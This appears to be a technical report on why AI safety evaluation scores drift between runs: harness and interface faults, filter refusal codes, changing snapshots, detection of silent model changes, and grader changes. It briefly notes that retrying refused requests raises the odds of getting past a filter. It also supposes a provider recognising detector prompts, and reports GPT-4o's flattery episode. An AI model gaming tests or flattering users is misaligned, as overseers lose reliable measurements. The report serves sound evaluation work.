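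Until 30 August 2026, Inspect's requests to Mistral also had a flat five-second timeout, which came from Mistral's own library and cut off any answer that took longer.

### New kinds of refusal

When a provider's filter blocks a request, the evaluator may receive a polite message, an empty reply with a code, or an error. Providers add new codes as they add new filters. A harness that doesn't recognise a code may treat the block as a technical fault. The run then stops or, if the evaluator has chosen to tolerate some errors, continues with that request left out of the score.

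AISI recorded several changes in 2026 to what Inspect counts as a filter stop. On 1 April, Inspect began to count OpenAI's cyber-policy code as one. It did the same on 30 August for OpenAI blocks that arrive partway through an answer, on 25 September for a refusal message from xAI's Grok, and on 1 October for OpenAI's biological-risk blocks. Before the last three changes, the affected items failed. Someone who upgraded Inspect between two runs could therefore see errors turn into refusals even though the provider's filter had not changed.

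These blocks fall on the requests that a safety evaluator cares about most. If a run loses the 5% of its items that are about pathogens, it no longer tests the same thing, whereas a run that loses 5% of its items to random network faults is still a fair sample of the test.

For Claude 5 and later, Anthropic's interface can pass a refused request to another model, but only if the evaluator asks for it. The rate of harmful responses is then a result for a combination of models. Inspect has supported this option since 15 June 2026 and records each case.

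Inspect can also retry a refused request. Until 21 August 2026, a user with caching switched on could get the stored refusal back on each retry, because Inspect cached filtered replies. It no longer does, so each retry now sends the request to the provider again. If a filter blocks a certain request 80% of the time, the probability that at least one of three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. When retries returned the stored refusal, it would have been 20%, because only the first attempt reached the provider.

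### Tool calls that change format

In a test that gives the model tools, such as a command line, the model writes each tool call in a set format, and the harness runs the call and sends back the result. If the format changes on either side, the model may lose access to its tools without any error.

When newer OpenAI models run in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, their tools are listed in a different part of the request than for older models. Until a release of 29 July 2026, the part of Inspect that connects outside agents to a model dropped this list, so the model received no tools. Such a model would score close to zero in a hacking test. With Grok, the fault was in how Inspect handled the model's responses. Until 22 September, if a test supplied its own code-execution tool, Inspect could treat the model's calls to that tool as calls to xAI's built-in version and silently discard them.

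Other faults leave the tools in place but interrupt their use. Agents running inside Inspect and using OpenAI's Responses interface could stall after their first tool call because a reply lacked an identifier that the agent's software expected. Inspect fixed this on 16 September 2026. In a transcript from such a run, the model makes one sensible tool call and then stops, much as a weak or unwilling model might.

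Forced tool calls matter for tests that score a model by which tool it calls. Suppose a test requires the model to choose between a "send_payment" tool and a "report_fraud" tool. If the provider lets a newer model answer in prose instead, a scorer that checks only for "send_payment" records no harmful action, even if the model agrees in prose to make the payment. For Claude models from 4.6 onwards that still accept a forced call, Inspect has enforced the call since 9 October 2026 even when the evaluator sets a reasoning effort, and the model skips its reasoning on that turn.

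### What 60 empty replies do to a score

Several of these faults appear in the results the same way, as a request with no answer. For example, a model given 500 harmful requests might produce 40 harmful answers (8%) in the old run. In the new run, 60 requests might get no answer, and the model might answer 44 of the other 440 harmfully.

If the empty replies count as refusals, the new rate is 44 out of 500, or 8.8%. If the evaluator drops them, it is 44 out of 440, or 10%. If all 60 would have been harmful, it is 104 out of 500, or 20.8%. An auditor could use the same log to report almost no change, a modest rise or a rate more than two and a half times the old one.

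Empty replies create more uncertainty here than chance does. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the difference between 8% and 10% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The empty replies leave a 12-point range of possible results, and a larger test with the same share of empty replies would not narrow that range.

Dropping the empty replies assumes that the 60 requests that produced them resemble the other 440, and often they don't. Sarkar's later experiment planned 627 outputs and obtained 557, and the paper warns that the missing ones were not missing at random, since a model that fails on a prompt is more likely to fail on it again. In a safety test, long and difficult requests use up the limit, and the most dangerous ones set off the filter.

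The old run can show how much this matters. If 25 of its 40 harmful answers came from the 60 requests that now return empty answers, the old rate on the 440 requests that both runs completed was 15 out of 440, or 3.4%. The new rate on those requests is 10%, so the model has become much more compliant on them, which the 8.8% figure doesn't reflect. If only two of the old harmful answers came from those 60, the old rate on the shared requests was 8.6%, and there is little sign of change.

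Which figure to report depends on why the replies were empty. If the provider's filter blocked all 60, 8.8% correctly measures what an outside user could get from the system, but not how the model would behave without the filter. If the model ran out of tokens or the connection timed out, none of the three figures is right, and the team should raise the relevant limit and resend the 60 requests.

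The causes are often mixed. If the log shows that 35 were filter blocks and 25 ran out of tokens, the evaluator can count the 35 as refusals. This narrows the possible range for the system as a whole to between 8.8% and 13.8% before anyone reruns the other 25. If a rerun is impossible, the evaluator should report the range.

Upgrading the harness can also move a score between these figures. Suppose all 60 were biological-risk blocks from OpenAI and the evaluator had set Inspect to tolerate errors. A September release would have failed those items, giving a score of 10%, while an October release would have recorded them as filter stops, which a typical grader counts as refusals, giving 8.8%.

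Since 25 September 2026, Inspect's simpler scorers have attached the reason "no_response" to empty answers. AISI states that this leaves the score values unchanged, so empty answers still affect the headline percentage as they did before, and the label helps only people who check for it.

### How large an interface effect can be

A measurement from September 2026 gives an idea of how large the effect can be. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for the same model on the same day: 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own context management, which determines what the model keeps in view as a long session grows. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models.

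ARC-AGI-3 tests capability by placing a model in unfamiliar interactive puzzles. It doesn't involve harmful requests, so the 37-point gap isn't an estimate for a refusal test. This particular effect should be close to zero in a test that sends one request and reads one reply, because there is no long session to manage. Tests of hacking or autonomous work are more like ARC-AGI-3, because the model takes many steps and has to remember what it has tried. If an evaluator tested Astra on such a task with one harness in spring and the other in autumn, the change of harness could affect the score more than any change the provider had made to the model.

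Evaluators may make this kind of switch unintentionally. Since February 2026, Inspect has offered an automatic mode that uses the provider's own method of shortening a conversation where one exists and otherwise has a model write a summary. When Inspect introduced this mode, provider methods were available only for OpenAI models and Claude 4.6. Two models in one results table may therefore have had their conversations shortened by different methods, and the method used for a given model may change once its provider adds the feature.

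### Checking two runs for interface changes

Most of these checks need only the two run logs, and an evaluator can do them in about an hour before looking at any change in the model.

1. Count the errors by type in each run. Rejected settings, missing endpoints, timeouts and rate limits have different causes, and a single total hides them. Read the warnings as well, because a setting that the harness dropped may appear nowhere else. Where the log contains the raw request, compare it with the settings the evaluator asked for.

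2. Count the empty replies and list the requests that produced them. Older logs won't have a "no_response" label, so search for answers that are blank or contain only spaces. If the list is concentrated in one category, such as biology, suspect a filter. If it consists mainly of long or difficult requests, suspect a token or time limit.

3. Compare the stop reasons, the labels that record why each reply ended. A normal stop, a length limit and a filter stop should make up similar shares of both runs if the same model is being tested. The labels themselves can be wrong. Until 3 September 2026, Inspect could tell an outside agent that a reply cut off by the length limit had ended normally, so a sample of the replies is worth reading.

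4. Compare token use per request, with reasoning counted separately if the provider reports it. A sudden fall to zero reasoning tokens suggests that the provider has ignored a setting, and a cluster of replies at exactly the limit means that the limit is too low. Inspect's own counting has changed. It has left cached text out of its input count for all providers since February 2026, and it has included Gemini's reasoning in the output count since July.

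5. Send a fixed set of test requests before every run and keep the replies. About 20 are enough if each one tests a particular part of the interface. One can have a system message that asks for a code word in every answer, which shows whether the system message arrives. Others can ask for a very long answer, call a harmless tool, or request token probabilities. Send one open-ended question ten times at temperature zero. Hosted models vary a little even then, but ten quite different answers suggest that the setting has no effect. Include a few requests that the filter blocked last time and a few harmless questions on the same subjects, so that a change in how the provider reports a block shows up before the main run.

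## Checking that the model is the one tested before

If the code and the interface match in both runs, the next step is to check the model. Comparing the model names in the two run logs is quick, but matching names are weak evidence that the same system answered both times. A provider can change much of the system around even a snapshot without changing the snapshot's name.

### What a snapshot name fixes

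By giving a model a snapshot name, a provider normally promises not to change its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The model's answers also depend on the rest of the system that runs it. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) count system prompts, tools, filters, serving software, hardware and routing as parts of the configuration that an evaluator tests. Providers update all of these on their own schedules.

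A bug in the software that runs a model on the provider's machines can make a sound model answer badly. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which proposes managing hosted models like other software dependencies, attributes what is apparently the same incident to a routing error that sent requests to the wrong servers.

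Hosts may also run the same model at different numerical precision. A host can save memory and money by storing the weights with fewer digits, but this slightly alters the model's calculations and sometimes its answers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compared seven companies that host other developers' models and found that only Together AI disclosed the precision. Filters differ between hosts too. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own interface does not, so the same GPT-5 snapshot may refuse more often on Azure.

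With an alias, even the weights can change. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for nineteen months while DeepSeek documented ten releases behind it. Some names are hard to classify as aliases or fixed identifiers. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic's fixed identifiers have carried no date since the Claude 4.6 generation, which makes them look like aliases, yet the same paper also gives "claude-sonnet-4-6" as an example of an alias. An evaluator has to look up the naming rules each provider used at the time of the run.

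OpenAI attaches a system fingerprint to some responses, a code that it says identifies the configuration that served the request. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026, 11,600 for each of six GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 model names. They sent the same prompt from the same account each time, at temperature zero. Even the most stable model name, the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, returned 37 different codes, and the most common one appeared in only 18.8% of responses. The April 2025 snapshot of GPT-4.1 returned 163 different codes.

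Most of the codes probably reflect routine differences between servers that have little effect on the answers, so the count of 163 doesn't mean that OpenAI changed GPT-4.1 163 times. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tracked the token probabilities of the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o from June to December 2025 and detected no change. Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 codes for the same snapshot, though over a later period that doesn't overlap with the first.

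The codes are more useful for identifying which snapshot an alias points to. The alias "gpt-4o" shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the two other GPT-4o snapshots, so it very likely pointed to the August version that spring. OpenAI has since marked the field containing the codes as deprecated and left it out of the newer Responses interface.

### How long a snapshot stays available

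Testing the old snapshot again is the surest way to find out whether a model has changed, but this is possible only until the provider retires the snapshot. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants, such as its Codex coding models. It may give as little as two weeks' notice for previews. It can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons.

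OpenAI announced the retirement of the first GPT-5 snapshot on 11 June 2026, exactly six months ahead. But in October it gave only three months' notice for two GPT-4o snapshots and the April 2025 snapshot of GPT-4.1. These look like generally available models, and OpenAI gave no reason in its notice for the shorter period. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, which could help an evaluator with a large enough budget.

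According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models, and cloud platforms may retire them on different dates. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it from its own interface. An evaluator who missed Anthropic's date could still have used the model there, though not necessarily with the same filters and serving software.

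Abraham and Bucknall note that Google automatically moves its Gemini aliases to each new stable version, but they give no minimum notice period. An evaluator using a Gemini snapshot as an anchor should look up that model's retirement date rather than assume Google will give six months' warning.

Even with a long notice period, a snapshot doesn't last long. The first GPT-5 snapshot dates from August 2025, so its planned life was 16 months. A team that tested it at launch and retests once a year could repeat the tests on it only once. In Sarkar's audit, ten of the fifteen models had been withdrawn, even though the audit covered a shorter period than many safety comparisons do.

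Anthropic explains in the Chinese version of its deprecation page that it retires models to free capacity for new ones. It acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative work. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make past models available again, but evaluators can't rely on regaining access when they plan tests.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

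The longest record of hosted models on a single task comes from materials science. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) asked GPT models to predict a material's band gap from its chemical formula. The band gap affects how well a material conducts electricity. They repeated the test with the same prompts and test items at intervals over the 18 months to December 2025. Each time, they measured the root mean square error, a typical size of error that gives extra weight to large mistakes.

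| Model | Average error (electronvolts) | Largest deviation from that average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 9% |
| Fine-tuned GPT | 0.84 | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 43% |

The smaller figures are hard to interpret because Venugopal and colleagues don't report how much the error would vary between two full runs of the test on the same day. Some or all of GPT-4's 9% could be due to chance.

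GPT-4o's 43% comes mostly from a sudden jump in November 2024. Venugopal and colleagues attribute it to an endpoint change on 20 November, which they call undocumented, but the OpenAI page they cite documents a new snapshot with that date in its name. They don't say whether they sent their requests to an alias or to a dated snapshot. If they used an alias, OpenAI may have redirected it to the new snapshot, as aliases allow. The fingerprint codes from 2026 complicate that explanation, because by then "gpt-4o" led to the August snapshot. OpenAI could have moved the alias and later moved it back, or the researchers could have used a different name. The jump is good evidence that a score can change overnight, but not that OpenAI altered a dated snapshot.

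*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) measures how chatbots behave in long conversations, including whether they flatter the user or push back. In mid-August 2025, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive behaviour through OpenAI's interface. In early October, the ratio was roughly reversed, although the model name was the same.

Different teams ran the two tests, so a difference in their methods could have contributed. But the results for GPT-4o, which served as an anchor, were about the same both times, so a general change in the test is less likely. A change that affected only GPT-5, such as a different amount of reasoning, is still possible.

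A provider can also change a model and change it back between two tests. In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced the problem to a training update that gave too much weight to users' immediate approval, and reversed the update within four days. As Ristea and Mavroudis point out, the model was called GPT-4o throughout, and researchers who had tested it days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied. A team that tested ChatGPT on the first of every month could have missed the episode.

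### How providers scored on disclosure

Providers sometimes announce such changes, and Abraham and Bucknall measured how consistently they do so. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models on 29 questions, using public documents and ordinary access to the interfaces. The average score was 44.4% of the maximum. OpenAI had the most points, 23 out of 37, and Meta had the fewest, with 8. Cohere scored a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI because two questions didn't apply to it.

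Most of the companies publish safety results. Seven gave quantitative safety measurements, and six documented substantial new safety testing for major releases. They disclosed much less about changes between releases. Eight had a public changelog, but only two flagged changes relevant to safety, such as a new filter or a change in what the model refuses. The paper gives inconsistent counts of how many describe behaviour changes in existing models, with four in the text and three in the score.

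No company let an outsider confirm that the model it serves today is the one in its safety report. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking" but doesn't explain how those names correspond to "gpt-5-2025-08-07", a snapshot customers can call. Anthropic came closest, because its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company tested the final released snapshot. But some of that report's figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. An evaluator who compared those figures with a new test of the public model might conclude that Anthropic had made it safer, when the two tests had covered different systems.

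A low score in this study means an outsider can't check whether the company did something, not that the company failed to do it. One person assigned all the scores, and the second author then checked the evidence for them. The exact ranking matters less than the score of zero for traceability, which the authors tried to disprove by searching for counterexamples.

### Detecting a change from outside

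An evaluator can look for undisclosed changes without the provider's help. The usual approach is to record how a model responds to a few short prompts, repeat them later, and test whether the two sets of responses differ by more than chance would explain. The 2025 method from Chauvin and colleagues does this with token probabilities:

1. Send the single letter "x" ten times. Ask for one token of output and the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Providers that offer these return between 5 and 20, as logarithms.
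2. Average each token's log probability over the ten responses. If a token is missing from a response, use the lowest value in that response.
3. Repeat both steps on the later date and calculate the average gap between the two sets of averages: S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|. Here n is the number of different tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i on the two dates.
4. Put all 20 responses together, split them at random into two groups of ten and calculate S again. Do this many times. The share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one is the p-value, and a small p-value suggests that the model or its serving has changed.

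Suppose three tokens had average log probabilities of −0.1, −2.5 and −5.0 in March, and −1.6, −0.3 and −4.7 in September. The gaps are 1.5, 2.2 and 0.3, so S is 1.33. The first token's probability fell from about 90% to 20%, and the second token became the most likely. The random splits are necessary because log probabilities fluctuate slightly even if nothing has changed. This happens partly because a server processes each request together with other users' requests.

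Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered copies of five small open models. It could detect a change as small as one step of further training. When it compared an altered copy with the original, and the original with itself, the altered copy got the higher S about 91.5% of the time. Another method, based on 100 algebra questions, reached 87.8%, and the margins of error overlap.

The main difference is cost. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring costs $0.14 a year with the letter "x" and $332 with the algebra questions. A single comparison of two dates with the algebra questions would cost about 75 cents, so a team that checks one model twice a year can afford either.

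The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (each one model at one host) from ten providers for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they compared the 24 hourly responses before each point with the 24 after it. They flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models, whose users might expect the most stability. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints but one in GPT-4o on Azure. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius, replied to questions about earlier suspected changes but wouldn't give details.

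Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, which relays requests to many hosts, returned token probabilities. For the rest, their 2026 paper describes a way to detect changes to a model using only its answers. At temperature zero, a model usually returns the same first token every time, but for some prompts two tokens are almost exactly tied in probability and the first token varies. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that it nearly always returns the same one of the two.

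To find such prompts, the evaluator sends many very short inputs three times each and keeps five that produce more than one answer. The evaluator records 50 answers to each as a reference and later collects three new answers to each. If two tokens are equally likely, three answers will all match by chance a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening for all five prompts is about one in a thousand, so that result would be strong evidence of a change.

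In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and identified lasting changes in eight. They estimated that hourly checks would cost $0.52 per endpoint a year. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of the eight changes. In January 2026, the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Together had announced this publicly, as the paper acknowledges, but a customer who hadn't read the announcement would still have seen the old model name in their own code.

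The method is harder to use on some of the models that matter most for safety. It needs a very low temperature and a visible first token, but several recent models reject the temperature setting and some hosts hide the reasoning that comes first. Chauvin and colleagues found suitable prompts for 78% of the 131 endpoints they surveyed, but they left out the more expensive models. For a model that allows neither method, an evaluator can ask a set of short questions many times and compare the answers. All these methods need a reference sample from before the change. If nobody collected one during the old run, the evaluator can only compare new answers with those saved from that run.

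### What a detected change means for safety

These detectors are far more sensitive than a safety evaluator needs. New chips, different serving software or one step of further training on ordinary conversations can set one off, and neither method identifies the cause. In one of the 37 cases, the token names changed but their probabilities did not, probably because the host had made a superficial change to how it split text into tokens. Changes like these are real but may not affect any of the model's refusals.

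The evaluator has to repeat the safety tests to find out whether safety has changed. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, suggests measuring the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes between versions, for example from a refusal to an answer. This can reveal changes that the total score hides. If a model newly complies with 20 of 400 harmful requests and newly refuses 20 others, its score stays the same even though 10% of the outcomes have changed. *RADE* treats such a figure as a reason to inspect those requests, because the changes may be improvements. The measure misses cases where the model complied both times but gave far more dangerous instructions the second time.

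To interpret a difference between two results, an evaluator needs to know how much an unchanged model's results vary. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends a null test, in which the evaluator compares two samples from the same model as if they came from different versions. It cites earlier work on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. If 5% of outcomes differ in a null test, a 6% difference between versions isn't clear evidence that the model changed.

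Safety may have changed even when a detector finds nothing. The test prompt "x" won't trigger a filter for biological or cyber requests, so a provider could remove such a filter without changing the response to it. A fault may also affect only some requests. If 16% of requests go to a faulty server at random, ten test requests will all miss it about 17% of the time, and one or two odd responses may not be enough for the detector to report a change. A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognise the test prompts and answer them as before.

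Getting the same score when repeating the safety tests doesn't prove that the model is the same. If a model gives 40 harmful answers to 400 requests both times, sampling error could hide a change of about four percentage points, or somewhat less if the evaluator compares the runs request by request. Kaplan argues that a report of no change should state how large a change the test could have missed.

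The choice of test also matters, because an evaluator who looks only at the overall score of a broad suite could miss a change in the model. Kaplan deliberately made two small open models less safe by training them on subtly harmful medical advice. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score didn't change, although the models had clearly shifted on self-interest and acceptance of human oversight.

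Reasoning can also hide a change. One of Kaplan's models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, a version trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful behaved no differently from one trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the model behaved steadily worse as the share of harmful advice in its training rose. Kaplan altered these small models on purpose, and ordinary provider updates may work differently. Still, testing both settings is worthwhile where a provider allows it, because customers may switch reasoning off to save money.

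### When the subject of an audit changes

Suppose an auditor tests a model before its release and certifies in March that it meets a safety standard. The company releases the model in April, changes its filter in May and moves it to new servers in June. By July, a customer who reads the certificate can't tell whether it applies to the system they're using. The audit's finding is still true of the March configuration, but the model name no longer identifies that configuration.

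Ristea and Mavroudis propose "referential security" to deal with this problem. In any safety claim, they separate whether a system passed the test from whether the name leads a later user to that same system. They call a claim "bound" if the name reliably leads to the tested configuration for the whole period, region and group of users the claim is meant to cover. Otherwise it is "unbound", even if the test result was correct. The March certificate became unbound when the company released something different from what the auditor had tested, or in May at the latest.

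Ristea and Mavroudis cite xAI's Grok as a real case. Regulators in Europe and the United States took action after reports in late December 2025 that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it is still unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem. An auditor who can't identify the versions has to repeat the whole audit on a fixed schedule or treat the system as uncertified.

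Their stronger remedy is cryptographic attestation, in which the provider runs the model in a protected area of the hardware and records a commitment to its weights and configuration. Each answer carries a signature that an auditor can check against the record without seeing the weights. Any change to the recorded configuration produces a different attestation report. The record would have to include the filters and the system prompt for the March certificate to be useful, because a signature covering only the weights would be the same before and after the May change.

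Providers could object to the cost of attestation. Ristea and Mavroudis accept that attestation on a commercial scale would need hardware support, major engineering work and a key management system that doesn't yet exist for AI. Mathematical proofs that a given model produced an answer would require less trust in the provider, but Chauvin and colleagues cite a system that takes several minutes to produce one for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow for a chatbot. Attestation also fails if the provider controls the whole attestation system and is willing to cheat.

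A better objection is that requiring exact identity is too strict. If every difference between servers counted as a new system, the GPT-4.1 snapshot with 163 fingerprint codes might have needed recertifying many times in two months. Strict rules could even make users less safe, because a company that discovers a way around its filter might delay an urgent fix for fear of losing its certificate. Ristea and Mavroudis define instability as a change to a "materially different" configuration, but they don't say which differences are material.

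Abraham and Bucknall suggest that a company log any change to a component, such as a filter or system prompt, within a fixed time. It would update its documentation if the model's behaviour on a large set of prompts changed by more than a set threshold. It would repeat the full safety evaluation only after a large change in capability, a significant change in refusals or the appearance of a new dangerous capability. Under these rules, the company in the example could change its filter in May without asking anyone, but it would have to log the change and repeat the full evaluation if refusals changed significantly.

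Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist because of compliance costs, greater exposure to audits and lost flexibility. Companies could also game the thresholds by keeping their scores steady on the known prompts while behaviour changed elsewhere. Secret prompts that auditors replace periodically would reduce that risk. Companies could reasonably object that publishing a filter's details might help attackers, but a log can give the date and type of a change without those details.

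Some of what the proposals require already exists. Replicate, another host, labels each deployment with a code calculated from its contents, so an evaluator can later confirm that the deployment is identical. This is probably easier for a host of packaged open models than for a company that runs its own model behind several filters and a router. But without new hardware, any company could name the exact snapshot in its safety report and publish dated notices of filter changes.

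Outside monitoring needs no new hardware, but it may need the provider's permission. Six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's study had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Abraham and Bucknall want legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest. Chauvin asks providers to disclose every change and to return token probabilities, at least for open models and for those that aren't at the frontier. He makes an exception for the most advanced closed models because competitors can use the probabilities to help copy a model. Auditors of those models would have to rely on repeated tests and the company's own notices.

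## Keeping the grader constant

A safety score can change when a different grader judges the answers, even if the code, interface and model stay the same. Many answers are hard to classify. SpeechMap, a project that tests how language models respond to requests for contentious speech, has found answers in which a model refuses to help and then writes exactly what the user asked for. One grader may record a refusal because of the opening sentence, while another records compliance because of the rest.

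When a grader returns a number, a very small change in the score can reverse the verdict. If a test counts every answer above 0.5 as toxic, an answer that scored 0.52 with the old grader and 0.48 with a retrained one no longer counts as toxic. When many answers score close to the cut-off, a slight shift in the grader can move the overall percentage counted as toxic by several points.

Many graders are hosted models, so their providers can redirect, alter or retire them like any other model.

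### Perspective and the HELM rankings

The best-documented case of a changing grader is Perspective, a free service that gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 and defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Publishers used it to moderate comments, and researchers used it as a grader. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw retrained Perspective's model without numbering the versions, and told users that it couldn't announce every update.

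Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect of this retraining on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers give a model the prompt and grade what it writes next. The set's original Perspective scores dated from before September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same sentences again in February 2023. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper's text gives 49%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way.

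Pozzobon and colleagues then turned to HELM, a public benchmark that kept adding new models without rescoring earlier ones. HELM had each of its 37 models write five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts, and reported the share that Perspective scored as toxic. In April 2023, they sent the stored continuations through Perspective again. The toxic share changed for 13 models, which altered 24 positions in the ranking, where first place goes to the least toxic model. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved the furthest, rising from 35th place to 23rd as its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 stayed at 10.1% but dropped three places because other models had overtaken it.

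Many models in the lower half of the ranking were only tenths of a point apart, so a jump of 12 places was less serious than it sounds. The least toxic models hardly moved. But after only about six months, HELM's table already mixed results from different versions of the grader. The newer version was more lenient, so models added later had an advantage over earlier ones.

Research on making models less toxic had the same problem, because researchers often copied older methods' scores from earlier papers and graded only their own method afresh. Pozzobon and colleagues regraded the stored outputs of UDDIA, a method published only a few months before their study, and its average worst-case toxicity score fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. When they also regraded the competing methods, UDDIA compared less favorably with them than it had at publication.

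Researchers also reported results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and they usually used the old 2020 scores to sort the prompts. By 2023, nearly half of the prompts in the toxic group no longer counted as toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues regraded only the continuations, measured toxicity fell, but it rose again when they regraded the prompts too, especially for toxic prompts. A team that replaces its grader therefore has to check whether the old one was also used to select or sort the test items.

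Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026 and won't help users move to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026, so only teams that already have access can grade stored answers before the shutdown. After that, nobody can grade a new model with Perspective or check an old score. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which a team could use to test a substitute. They also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. A substitute that processes the whole text may score long answers differently for that reason alone.

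### Mental-health answers under new graders

In *CARE-MH*, Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026) repeated three published tests of how language models respond to people who ask for mental-health support. One of them, MentalChat16K, originally used GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro as graders, and both have since been retired. Sprigler and colleagues replaced them with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. The new graders judged ten open models on 200 questions, scoring seven qualities from 1 to 10.

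The new graders gave lower scores for nearly every quality. Scores for active listening, empathy and attention to the person's whole situation dropped the most, while those for safety and open-mindedness changed less. Someone who compared the old and new scores without checking whether the graders had changed could conclude that the models had become less caring.

Sprigler and colleagues describe the graded answers as identical to the old ones, but their settings list and limitations section describe new answers generated from the same open models. Chance is unlikely to lower the averages for nearly every quality across 200 questions, so the graders probably caused most of the drop, though a difference in how the two teams generated the answers could have contributed. The paper shows the old scores only in a chart, so the exact size of the drop is hard to state.

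Their results for another test, CounselBench, give a cleaner comparison because several graders judged the same answers. One question was whether an answer contained medical advice that only a licensed professional should give. The table shows how often each of eight graders said yes for 100 answers by Gemini-2.5-Pro and 100 answers by people.

| Grader | Gemini-2.5-Pro's answers flagged | People's answers flagged |
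|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18% | 16% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 5% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 4% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 3% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 3% | 6% |

An evaluator who graded the same answers with GPT-4.1 in one run and GPT-5 in the next would report that improper medical advice had fallen from 18% to 3%. The graders also disagree on whether the model or people give more of it. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged the model's answers more than twice as often as the people's. Gemini-2.5-Flash flagged the people's answers more often, though with 100 answers from each source, its five-point gap could be due to chance.

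All eight graders gave average toxicity ratings between 1.00 and 1.04 on a five-point scale. This is weak evidence that they agree about toxicity in general, because hardly any of these answers were offensive.

For MentalBench, the third test, one of the original graders was GPT-4o, which was still available. When Sprigler and colleagues used it again to grade models that hadn't changed, the results nearly matched the published ones.

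Some of the new graders couldn't run with the old settings. GPT-5 required a temperature of 1, while CounselBench's other graders ran at 0. Some new graders used up their token limit on reasoning and returned incomplete verdicts, so Sprigler and colleagues raised the limit to 4,096 tokens. Changing the grader can therefore introduce interface problems that an evaluator has already ruled out for the tested model.

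### Graders that close in January 2027

OpenAI has scheduled GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini for shutdown on 14 January 2027, three months after it gave notice. It recommends gpt-6-luna as the replacement for all four. Fine-tuned versions will close on the same day, including any that a team has trained as its own grader. Sprigler and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 in 2026 to replace retired graders, so it will also need to be replaced soon. GPT-5, another grader in the table above, is scheduled for shutdown on 11 December 2026.

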